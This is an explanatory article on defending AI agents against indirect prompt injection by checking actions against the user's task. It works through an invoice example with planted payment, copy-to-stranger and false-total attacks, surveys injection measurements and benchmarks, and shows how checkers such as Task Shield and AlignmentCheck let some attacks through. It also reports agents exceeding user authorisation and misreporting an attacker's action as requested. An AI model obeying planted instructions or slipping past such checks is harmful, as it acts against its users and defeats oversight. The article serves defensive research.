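# Checking an AI agent's actions against the user's task as a defence against indirect prompt injection

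## Indirect prompt injection and the idea of checking actions against the task

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until they finish a task. The attacker reaches the agent indirectly, by planting instructions in something it will read while working for a user, such as a web page, an email or a file. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions, with the user's access and in the user's name.

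Many defences look for text that resembles an attack. Others instead compare each action the agent is about to take with the user's request, and block any action that doesn't serve it. These defences aim for what researchers call task alignment, which means that every action the agent takes serves the user's task.

### How an agent comes to obey a document

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model combines the user's request and any standing instructions into a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a function with particular arguments, such as one that sends an email. For a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the output to the prompt and sends the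 prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer, and the model bases each new decision on a prompt that includes what the tools have returned so far.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, put the same loop into symbols. Lightly simplified, at step t the model works from

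Hₜ = (s, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are what its tools returned. The next action consists of some text plus a set of tool calls, and the loop ends when that set is empty. The attacker gets in through the o's.

The model receives every u and o as one stream of text, so nothing in this arrangement forces it to treat an o differently from a u. Developers put tags around each part to mark its role (system, user, tool output and so on), and they train models to follow instructions from some roles and treat text from others only as information.

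Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models identify the source of text by its role tag. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. They then took text written in the style of a user and tagged it as tool output. Across four models, the probe still rated it 76% to 88% likely to be user text and never more than 20% likely to be tool output, so the style of the text outweighed its tag.

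The same confusion correlates with whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent that was summarising a web page to upload a private file. The planted command was always the same, and only the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2% when the probe rated the command least like user text to 70% when it rated it most like user text. The surrounding text might also influence the model in other ways, but the correlation held even among versions that claimed the same role. The probed models were mid-sized, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the explanation applies to the largest models.

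### The threat model and an invoice

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what a defence can trust and what an attacker can do. In the standard threat model for indirect prompt injection, which He and colleagues spell out, the system prompt and the user's task are trustworthy. The attacker can write anything into the content that tools return, and may know how the defence works, except for secret credentials. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the software that runs the tools.

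Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, where the user is the adversary and refusing is often the right response. In indirect prompt injection, the user is legitimate and wants the work done, so an agent that stops whenever it meets something odd gives the attacker an easy way to block the work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice and email the summary to a manager, Dana. The honest run needs two tool calls, one to read the file and one to send an email to Dana. But somebody has added text to the invoice, and that text could be after several different things:

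- **An added payment.** The agent calls a payment tool and sends money to the attacker. Nothing in the request involves paying anyone, so the choice of tool already gives the attack away.
- **A copy to a stranger.** The agent emails the summary to Dana and also to an address the attacker chose. It needs the email tool anyway, so only the recipient is wrong.
- **A false total.** The agent reads the file and emails Dana, exactly as asked, but the summary gives an amount that the attacker made up. Both calls are the right ones, and the damage sits inside the body of the email.

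The example is plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (October 2026) reports a similar case described by the security firm Barracuda. An invoice email contained a hidden block with instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details.

### Injections on the public web

People are attempting indirect prompt injection on the open web, though mostly without much skill. In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match, and reviewed the results by hand. The last two steps were necessary because most matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

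The rest were largely pranks, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, notes steering AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI crawlers away. A small number of injections were meant to extract data, and some instructed the agent to delete the user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this figure was given without counts, so it shows little more than the direction of change.

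Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight in a million. Site operators themselves had written four fifths of them. The team also had 13 models summarise pages containing such text, in 5,200 trials. Compliance with the injected instructions was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

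Those low rates don't measure the general level of danger. Both teams searched for stock phrases, so they mostly caught crude attempts and would have missed an attack that reads like ordinary business prose. Neither team searched anyone's inbox, where invoices usually arrive.

### From suspicious text to unjustified actions

A filter would struggle with the instruction to copy in a stranger, because the attacker can phrase it as a polite note from an accounts department, asking that correspondence about the invoice also go to a records address. Honest invoices contain lines like that, so a filter strict enough to block the note would also get in the way of normal work. The resulting action is easy to judge against the user's request, though, because the user named only Dana.

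Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) gave the approach its name in *The Task Shield*. They propose replacing the question "Is this harmful?" with "Does this serve the intended tasks?" A harmless instruction can still fail the second test. That test should also hold up better against attacks, according to He and colleagues, because it relies on the user's task, which stays the same however the attacker rewords the planted text.

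OpenAI, which runs agents at scale, also argues against relying on filters. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an email disguised as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials, and it worked in 50% of tests. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such attacks because catching them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

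The user's request supplies some of that context, but this email would have been a difficult case for a task check too. The user had asked for deep research into every source that might bear on a new-employee process, and the attacker's step involved looking up an employee's details. The broader the request, the more actions can pass as serving it. The extreme case is a delegated task such as "do the items on my to-do list", where outside content determines the actions. The false total shows a different limit of task checks, since an email to Dana serves the task whatever number it contains.

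Two other defences try to make the model itself separate instructions from data. Delimiting puts markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. It's easy to add, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as data, and the role-tag experiments suggest that the way text sounds can influence the model more than its label does.

The instruction hierarchy sets whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and developers now train it into models. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user, tool. Their additional training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its robustness against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose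 from 63.8% to 88.2%, so it still failed more than one time in ten.

The hierarchy and task alignment treat the payment added to the invoice differently. In Guo and colleagues' formalisation of the hierarchy, each rank's instructions, from the highest down, narrow the set of all possible responses. If a rank's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores them. The user wants a summary sent to Dana, the invoice contains an instruction to send money to someone else, and the agent can do both. Because these instructions don't conflict, the rule, read literally, allows the payment unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids it. (Training does better than the literal rule, because the model also learns to recognise planted instructions in tool output and ignore them.) Task alignment is stricter because it requires an action to help with what the user asked for, not just be compatible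 with it. A developer can use both.

### AgentDojo and three ways of counting

Researchers need a shared set of tasks and attacks to compare defences. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides one in a simulated environment, and both the Task Shield team and He and colleagues test on it. It has four suites, each with its own tools and dummy data: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Every user task in a suite is paired with every attacker goal in that suite, which produces 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attacked cases from 97 user tasks and 27 goals. In one banking task, similar to the invoice example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. One attacker goal in that suite is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

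Ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

One of their early results shows why the details of an action matter. They had GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted content (anything a tool returns that someone other than the user may have written), and then withheld the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But in 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The same is true of the copy to a stranger, because the attack needs only the email tool, which the agent must keep to write to Dana.

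Three measures recur throughout this research. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user task. Suppose the invoice agent gets the summary to Dana in 9 of 10 clean runs, so that its benign utility is 90%. It then goes through 20 runs in which the invoice asks for a copy to a stranger:

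| Outcome of the attacked run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Dana gets a correct summary and nobody else does | 12 |
| Dana and the stranger both get it | 3 |
| Only the stranger gets it | 1 |
| The agent stops and sends nothing | 4 |

The attack success rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. Utility under attack is 15 in 20, or 75%, by the definition that He and colleagues use, which counts every run in which Dana got the summary. Debenedetti and colleagues count only the runs that also had no adversarial side effects, which gives 12 in 20, or 60%. Judging a defence takes all three measures, because an agent that refused to handle any invoice would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless.

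An attack success rate means little unless we know how hard the attacker tried. A static attack is a text fixed in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is revised repeatedly in response to how the defended agent behaves. Debenedetti and colleagues argued from the start that a fixed set of attacks makes a poor test, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and little else. They left AgentDojo open for others to add new attacks.

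He and colleagues measured the difference between static and adaptive attacks. They tested a range of existing defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. These rates averaged 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference probably reflects the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the team tried them on only 40 cases, drawn from those already known to be vulnerable, while the static figures come from 420.

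## Defining when an action stays within the task

A checker is the model or program that decides whether an action stays within the user's task. Before building one, a developer must define "within the task". Researchers have proposed several definitions, three of which cover most of the range. All three rule out the payment added to the invoice, but they give different results for the copy to a stranger. All three are also hard to apply to a request like "do the items on my to-do list".

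### Actions that help the user

Jia and colleagues first define a task instruction as any directive in a message that could guide what the agent does. Task instructions include the user's requests, the agent's own plans and tool calls, and directives in a tool's output. In the invoice example, the request to email Dana, the agent's call to the email tool and the attacker's added line are all task instructions.

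Next comes a relation between two instructions. ContributesTo(e, t) is true if e helps achieve the goal of t, given the conversation so far. An instruction e satisfies the alignment condition if it helps with at least one thing the user asked for:

there is a user instruction t such that ContributesTo(e, t) = True

A conversation is task-aligned when all of the agent's own instructions, meaning its plans and tool calls, satisfy this condition.

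Task alignment covers only what the agent plans and does, so a poisoned invoice breaks it only if the agent plans to follow the attacker's instruction or follows it. An action can help with the task indirectly, so the agent may read the invoice even though reading it sends nothing to Dana. An agent that does nothing is also perfectly task-aligned, because it has no instruction that could fail the condition. This is one more reason to measure utility separately.

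But "helps" is a test of relevance, and an action can be relevant without being permitted. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to email Alice and it emails Bob. They count this as misaligned, which is easy to accept, because an email to Bob does nothing for the user's goal. Now suppose the invoice agent sends a single email with Dana as the recipient and the stranger in copy. That call does achieve what the user asked for, so it contributes, and nothing in the definition says that it must do nothing else. If the agent sends the stranger a separate email, the second call helps with nothing and fails. The verdict depends on how the agent happens to package the same leak. (Task Shield, the checker that Jia and colleagues built on these definitions, is stricter than they are, because its prompt also tells the model to reject calls whose arguments don't fit the request.)

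Agents often complete the user's task while exceeding their authorisation. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They completed the task in most of those runs, and runs in which they overstepped without completing it made up only 1.5% of the total.

One way to fix the definition is to add conditions. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. It counts an action as aligned only if the action serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can be interpreted as contributing to the task. An aligned action may still be clumsy or fail. Under this definition, sending the copy to a stranger is not aligned, however the agent packages it.

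People seem able to apply this definition consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. In all the attacked runs, the attack had succeeded, which probably made the misaligned actions easier to spot. The definition also depends on the word "unauthorised" without explaining where authority comes from.

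By contrast, Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tests only whether an action is permitted and ignores its relevance to the task. Each task t comes with a fixed set Iₜ of permitted actions and resources, and the model counts as compromised if it makes a request q that is not in Iₜ. This test is exact and a program can run it, but somebody has to write each set, which Hagverdiyev did by hand for 128 scenarios. The test would also pass a pointless action if it were in Iₜ.

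The test measures bad requests separately from their consequences, which a plain attack success rate does not. After reading planted text, five small models made 2,054 requests outside their task's permissions. With broad credentials, 1,649 of these succeeded and the rest failed for other reasons. None succeeded when credentials were limited to the task, although the models were just as compromised.

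### Four properties that must hold together

A command to delete a file is routine when it comes from the file's owner and an attack when it comes from a stranger's document. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that no definition can work from the action alone. In a companion paper, *Position* (2026), they report that one of them examined all 45 injection tasks in the AgentDojo and WASP benchmarks and could construct, for each one, an ordinary situation in which a user would ask for the same action. For instance, a user might change the recipient of a recurring payment because their landlord has switched banks.

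The framework therefore requires four properties of every action, which its authors illustrate with a cooking assistant:

- Task alignment means that the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and that the run so far still pursues it. An assistant that is supposed to order ingredients breaks this if it starts shopping for a skillet the recipe recommends.
- Action alignment means that the next action serves the objective. Switching on the microphone to pick up ideas for ingredients does not, even though it might turn up something useful.
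- Source authorisation means that the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, such as the user.
- Data isolation means that information goes only where permissions allow. The assistant breaks this if it mentions one user's grocery budget to another user.

What Jia and colleagues call task alignment is closest to action alignment here, so the names can mislead. The microphone example also shows that an action can help with the task without serving it. Siu and colleagues define action alignment as contributing to the objective, but their verdicts on examples also depend on what they think the user would allow.

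The combined definition, slightly simplified, counts an action aₜ as secure if and only if all of the following hold:

1. o₀ ∈ O and H_Tr(Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 (task alignment)
2. Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 (action alignment)
3. for every source s of every input that instructed aₜ: s ∈ S_auth or Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 1 (source authorisation)
4. for every source s of the data in the call and every destination s′: (s, s′) ∈ R (data isolation)

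Here o₀ is the user's objective, O is the set of objectives the agent may pursue, and Trₜ₋₁ is the run so far. S_auth is the set of authenticated sources, and R lists the permitted information flows.

The definition relies on five oracle functions, which by definition always return the right answer, whether or not anyone knows how to build them. One extracts the objective o₀ from the user's prompt. H_Tr determines whether the run so far serves that objective, and Hₐ does the same for the next action. A fourth identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and a fifth traces each input to its sources.

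Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are far from this. A language model can approximate the judgements about alignment, but perhaps not reliably when someone is trying to fool it. Determining which input instructed an action is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Whether a particular input instructed an action may not have a yes-or-no answer, because inputs influence a model by degrees.

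They also hold that all four properties are necessary ("No strict subset suffices"). They argue this by giving, for each property, a violation that the others would miss. In the source authorisation example, the assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads an instruction on the recipe website to use a particular payment card. The run is still about dinner, and paying by card serves the order, so task alignment and action alignment both hold. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should decide which card to use.

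Their formula, however, allows the payment because it doesn't restrict who may choose the card. The source condition holds whenever Hₐ = 1, which the action condition already requires, so the source condition never rules out an action that meets the action condition.

The "or" that causes this has a good reason. When a user tells the agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent should set the oven to the temperature the website gives, even though the website is not an authenticated source. The "or" keeps this from counting as a violation, but it also lets the payment card through. A definition that separates the two cases would have to state which decisions the user left to the website, and the formula has no term for that. The case for four separate properties is therefore convincing as Siu and colleagues describe them in words, but the formula doesn't capture it.

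They also do not claim that the four properties are sufficient. The properties account for the attacks documented in the 87 papers they analysed, but a fifth might be needed to explain a future attack. Sequences of actions are a known difficulty because each step could serve the task when judged separately. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a repository and later make the repository public.

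The two papers also define indirect prompt injection differently. The framework requires both an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. In the position paper, Siu and colleagues require only the unauthenticated source, and they judge action alignment against whatever objective the agent is currently pursuing. If an attacker hijacks an agent into deleting files, the agent passes action alignment because deleting files serves its new objective, but it fails source authorisation and task alignment. Comparing defences that claim to check "action alignment" therefore requires knowing which objective each one checks against.

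### Sorting harm by what the user endorsed

*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, takes a different route and classifies the attacks. It looks only at effects, the points where the agent acts on the outside world or releases an answer. For each effect there are two things to establish. One is whether the user's task authorises the effect, including its arguments. The other is whether the task endorses the information that went into it. This splits all harmful runs into three groups that don't overlap:

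- Unauthorised effects, where the task doesn't cover the action or one of its arguments.
- Authorised effects that use information the task did not endorse. An example would be a summary that goes to Dana as requested, but with a total that planted text led the agent to copy from a different supplier's invoice.
- Harm within what the task endorses. The paper's example is a user who asks the agent to reply to an email on the basis of its thread, when the attacker controls only what the reply contains.

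Asking about information separately avoids the mistake of treating every action that untrusted content influenced as suspect. If a user asks the agent to pay Alice but doesn't give her account number, the agent has to look it up. The tool result then shapes the payment, but the payment is still authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested how badly such cases can mislead a defence that measures influence. In 24 matched cases, it moved a value that the task needed from the user's message to a legitimate tool result and changed nothing else. The influence score shifted towards "attack" every time, and on average it shifted further than when the action was unauthorised.

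The APEX defence addresses the first two groups with an authorisation contract, which lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for their arguments. It sets this contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The paper places the third group outside its threat model, on the grounds that the problem is in what the user authorised and that solving it requires a task-specific safety policy. This division is fair, but it means the definition offers less protection when more of the harm falls in the third group, as happens when the user's request is loosely worded.

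### Three verdicts on the invoice

Applied to the three attacks on the invoice agent, the definitions give these results:

| Attack | Jia and colleagues: does it help? | Siu and colleagues: do all four properties hold? | *APEX*: which kind of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added payment | No, so misaligned | No. The payment doesn't serve the objective, and its instruction came from the invoice | Unauthorised effect |
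| Copy to a stranger | No as a separate email. Yes as a copy of Dana's email | No, if permissions bar sending the data to that address. Otherwise it depends how strictly one reads "serves" | Unauthorised effect, because of the recipient |
| False total | Yes, so aligned | Yes, on a literal reading | Harm within what the task endorses |

These approaches treat the email copied to a stranger differently because they judge different amounts of the call at once. Jia and colleagues give one verdict on the whole call, so a useful call can pass even if it also does something harmful. APEX requires a justification for every argument, so it rejects an extra recipient wherever one appears. In the framework, Hₐ is also a single verdict on the whole call, but data isolation may still catch the leak, depending on who wrote the permissions. A company that lets its agents email suppliers freely would probably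 have a rule broad enough to allow the copy to the stranger too.

None of the definitions clearly rules out the false total. Siu and colleagues come closest. They treat a falsified result from a tool that an attacker has taken over as a breach of task alignment, because it leads the run away from what the user wanted. By the same reasoning, the email to Dana would also be a breach, but only if H_Tr has access to the true total. A real checker receives an invoice, a summary that matches it, and the right recipient.

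Under APEX, the verdict depends on how precisely the contract describes the source. If the contract allows any figure from the invoice, a harmful false total counts as endorsed by the task. If it allows only the figure in the "amount due" field, a number from a note the attacker added elsewhere on the page is not endorsed, and the defence can detect it. A more precise contract doesn't help if the attacker can change the field itself.

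### When the user delegates the decisions

So far, outside content has only supplied details for a task the user set, but it can also supply the tasks themselves. Jia and colleagues contrast two requests. For "schedule an appointment with the dentist", the agent looks up the dentist's contact details, which doesn't change the task. For "complete my to-do list tasks", a tool returns a list with instructions to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries. The agent should do both, even though the user named neither.

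Suppose the list is shared, and somebody has added an item telling the agent to transfer money to an account the user has never paid. The user's instruction covers whatever the list contains, so under the ContributesTo relation this transfer helps complete the list just as paying the electricity bill does. The test was supposed to work however the attacker worded the text, but here its standard comes from that text.

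The framework runs into the same problem. If the objective is to complete the list, the transfer serves it, so Hₐ is 1, and the "or" in the source condition allows that condition to be met even though a stranger wrote the item. The position paper is stricter, since a command must come from a source that the deployer has authorised to give commands. The agent then can't pay the electricity bill unless the list is authorised, but authorising the list gives the planted item the same standing as the legitimate ones. Provenance, the record of which source a value came from, would help if it showed who wrote each item, but it wouldn't help a user who says "do what this email asks", because someone else wrote the whole email.

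*APEX* acknowledges that a contract fixed in advance cannot fully express a request to carry out the to-dos in an email, because the to-dos are not yet known.

It's tempting to forbid all instructions from outside content and accept the loss, but the loss is large. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, took 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer's command line, removed a necessary detail from each request and placed it in a file or other output the agent would come across. Next to it they put an irrelevant instruction. They define task alignment as using the first while ignoring the second, and score it as

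T = U × R

where U is the share of runs in which the agent sees the necessary detail and solves the task, counting only tasks it can solve with full instructions, and R is the share of irrelevant instructions it sees and doesn't carry out. An agent that does nothing scores zero, whereas it would pass Jia and colleagues' definition. GPT-5.5 had the highest U, at 85%, but an R of only 27%, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72%, with a U of 77% and an R of 94%. The team also tried six defences against prompt injection, and found that those which stopped agents following the irrelevant instructions often stopped them using the necessary details as well. The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so these scores don't show how the agents would fare against an attacker.

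Whether an instruction is legitimate can depend entirely on the user's request. In *IBBench-Light*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models each record, such as an email containing a reference code and a short procedure, with two requests. One was to apply the procedure and the other was only to report the code. The best of four small models, Qwen3-4B, got 132 of 144 right when it had to apply the procedure and 109 when it had to report the code, but it handled both requests correctly for only 97 records. In 15 of the reporting cases, it returned the procedure's result instead. Some of the other errors were in formatting or arithmetic, so the scores understate how well the model told the two requests apart.

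A developer can write the exception for delegation into the agent's instructions. In an experiment in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), the system prompt instructed the agent to ignore requests inside tool output unless the user had explicitly asked it to carry them out. The usual, stricter wording would have forbidden one of the test's legitimate tasks, in which the user asks the agent to do a task described in a file. However, the exception depends on the agent correctly remembering what the user asked for. When an attack still succeeded, the agent reported having created the attacker's file "as requested".

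Two other papers state the principle that a definition would need. According to *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), information found during a run can fill in details of what the user has already authorized, but it can't extend that authorization. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. An agent should obey an authenticated permission checker if the developer tells it to, but a document that merely claims to hold an official decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool's output.

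This settles the dentist's phone number and probably the payment card, but not the to-do list, because the user gave the list authority over what to do without saying how much. *APEX* suggests setting limits by stating who may supply instructions and which actions those instructions may authorise, and asking the user for approval whenever the limits need to change. A user might allow the list to trigger purchases of up to $100 and payments to companies they have paid before. The agent could then pay the electricity bill, but would need the user's approval to transfer money to an unknown account. It would still buy $40 of gift cards if an attacker added that to the list.

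## Having a language model check each instruction and tool call

The most direct way to apply a definition of "within the task" while the agent is working is to ask a language model whether each action helps the user. Task Shield, the checker that Jia and colleagues built on their definition, checks every message that the agent writes or a tool returns. Meta's AlignmentCheck checks each action the agent takes. Both work through prompts alone, so a developer can add them to an existing agent without training a model.

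### How Task Shield handles each message

Task Shield first has a language model list the instructions in each new message. Jia and colleagues wrote the prompt to err on the side of listing too much, because an attacker's instruction that isn't on the list never gets checked. The model has to include instructions embedded in other text, rewrite questions as instructions, and note when one task depends on the result of another. The next step depends on where the message came from.

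If a message came from the user, Task Shield adds its instructions to a stored list, the user task set, without checking them. For the invoice request, the set might contain "Summarise the invoice" and "Email the summary to Dana".

When a message comes from the agent, Task Shield checks its text and any tool calls against the set of user tasks. A tool call that fails the check doesn't run. If either the text or a tool call fails, Task Shield returns feedback and the agent tries again, for several rounds if necessary.

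Task Shield labels each instruction that came from a tool with the tool's name and the arguments of the call that returned it, and then checks the instruction. When an instruction fails the check, the agent still receives the tool's original output, with feedback attached. In the feedback, Task Shield identifies the instruction, warns the agent not to follow it, repeats the user's instructions, and asks the agent to finish any that are incomplete.

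Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Task Shield allows the agent's call to read the file, finds that the payment instruction is unrelated to the user task set, and gives the agent the invoice with a warning. The planted text stays in the agent's prompt, so the agent may still try to make the payment. If it does, the last barrier is the check on tool calls, which stops the payment.

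Only user messages can add to the user task set, so an instruction in the invoice can't become a goal that Task Shield checks against. This protection would fail if the user pasted the invoice's text into the request, because the model would list the attacker's instruction among the user's own. The algorithm also never removes anything from the set. If the user had asked the agent to pay a different supplier earlier in the conversation, that instruction would still be in the set, and a new payment might seem to serve it.

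### Scoring the invoice example

To check an instruction or tool call e, the model gives it a score s(e, t) from 0 to 1 for each instruction t in the user task set. A score of 1 means e contributes directly to t, and 0 means it doesn't contribute at all. Intermediate steps and reasonable attempts score in between. For example, if the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free should score high. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it should get a medium score, because the search might not find it.

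Task Shield then adds up the scores:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), over every t in the user task set

In the main text of the paper, an instruction or tool call e is misaligned if and only if its total score, S(e), is 0. Scores can't be negative, so the total is 0 only when every score is 0. The rule therefore matches Jia and colleagues' definition, under which an action passes if it helps with at least one thing the user asked for.

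Jia and colleagues adopted the scale, even though the result is only pass or fail, because the model gave unstable answers when it had to choose between "aligned" and "not aligned", and sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. With a scale, the model can give such a step a low score that is still enough to pass.

The following table uses invented scores to show the arithmetic:

| Tool call | Score for "Summarise the invoice" | Score for "Email the summary to Dana" | Total | Result |
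|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Runs |
| Look up Dana's address | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Runs |
| Email Dana | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Runs |
| Pay the attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Email the stranger separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | Blocked |
| Email Dana with the stranger in copy | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Runs |

The last call gets through because Task Shield, like the definition behind it, judges the call as a whole. A strict model might still block this email, since the prompt says to give a 0 when the arguments don't fit the request. But these arguments partly fit, and the prompt doesn't cover that case. A model could easily lower the score for the extra recipient without giving a 0, and the call would then be allowed because only a 0 is flagged.

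Task Shield could also catch this attack when the invoice first comes back. At that point, the request to send a copy elsewhere is a separate instruction, so it could well score 0 and trigger a warning. The attack would then succeed only if the agent ignored the warning.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix differs slightly because it flags any total up to a threshold, ε. The two versions agree if ε is 0. With the invented scores, setting ε to 0.6 would catch the copied email, but it would also block the lookup of Dana's address, which the agent may need. No threshold can block the leak and allow the lookup here, because the email that leaks the summary contributes more to the user's task than the lookup does.

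A threshold above 0 would also make the result depend on how many instructions the user gave. If ε were 0.3, a useful step that scores 0.3 for the user's only instruction would fail, but a doubtful step that scores 0.1 for each of four instructions would pass with a total of 0.4.

### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source collection of security checks for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as experimental. The collection also includes PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that looks for the typical wording of attacks.

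After each action, AlignmentCheck sends a language model the user's request, the agent's latest action and stated reasoning, and a trace of the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. The model writes down what it observes, reasons about it, and answers whether the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. The prompt includes six worked examples. In one, the agent is misaligned because it opens the user's private notes when asked for a summary of the news. In another, the agent checks whether David is free before scheduling a meeting with him, which is fine.

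The agent's reasoning is useful evidence because agents often state why they are doing something, even when the reason is that a website told them to. One of Chennabasappa and colleagues' examples shows why the original request matters too. A user had asked a shopping agent to fill a cart, and a search result contained planted text posing as a new request from the user. The agent then reasoned that the user had changed their mind and now wanted a list of saved apartments, which is plausible on its own but doesn't fit the original request. All six of the Llama models that served as checkers flagged the action, but the smallest, with about a billion parameters, wrongly cited a product search that was a legitimate part of the task.

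AlignmentCheck's prompt limits the model to judging the latest action, with the trace as context, although Chennabasappa and colleagues write that AlignmentCheck reasons over the entire trace. An attack spread over several steps could therefore pass if each step looked acceptable when the model judged it.

The prompt is also lenient. Under it, the model should assume an action is not misaligned when in doubt, and should pass any action related to the request, even if it isn't directly aligned with it. An email to Dana with the stranger in copy would therefore probably pass. A separate email sending the stranger the same summary might pass too, since it is arguably related to the user's request.

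Chennabasappa and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models, with Llama 4 Maverick as the checker. The attack success rate fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while benign utility fell from 0.48 to 0.43. Adding PromptGuard 2 lowered the attack success rate to just under 0.02, with little further loss of utility.

The test used recordings, so it measures whether the checker notices an attack but not how the agent would respond to being stopped. An attack counts as prevented if the checker raises a flag at any point in the run, even after the harmful action. The recordings also cover only one static attack.

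On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, half of them with attacks, the same checker caught over 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the harmless runs. Smaller models were much less usable. Some blocked attacks well on AgentDojo but flagged so much legitimate work that utility fell severely.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, tested AlignmentCheck on a GPT-4o agent. It cut the average success rate of four static attacks on AgentDojo from 15.6% to 1.7%. Benign utility fell from 80.4% to 77.3%, and the agent used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

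The results were much worse on Agent Security Bench, where AlignmentCheck only cut the attack success rate from 31.0% to 13.8%. In this benchmark, the attacker's goals involve tools that resemble the ones a user's task might need. In one case, the user wanted to compare the past performance of investment portfolios, and the attack led the agent to try to create an account. The checker's output said that this wasn't directly aligned with the task but that an account might give access to the necessary data, so it allowed the call. A checker prompted to give the agent the benefit of the doubt is prone to this kind of mistake. Task Shield, which instructs its model to give a score of 0 to any step in text that it can't justify as necessary, let through only 0.3% of attacks on the same benchmark.

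### Choosing what to check and how to respond

Task Shield checks both what the agent reads and what it does, whereas AlignmentCheck checks only what it does. Checking tool outputs lets Task Shield warn the agent before it acts. In Jia and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo's Slack suite, which has 105 attacked cases, five attacks succeeded when Task Shield checked only tool outputs, eight when it checked only tool calls, and one when it checked everything. The differences amount to only a few cases, but they suggest each check catches some attacks the other misses.

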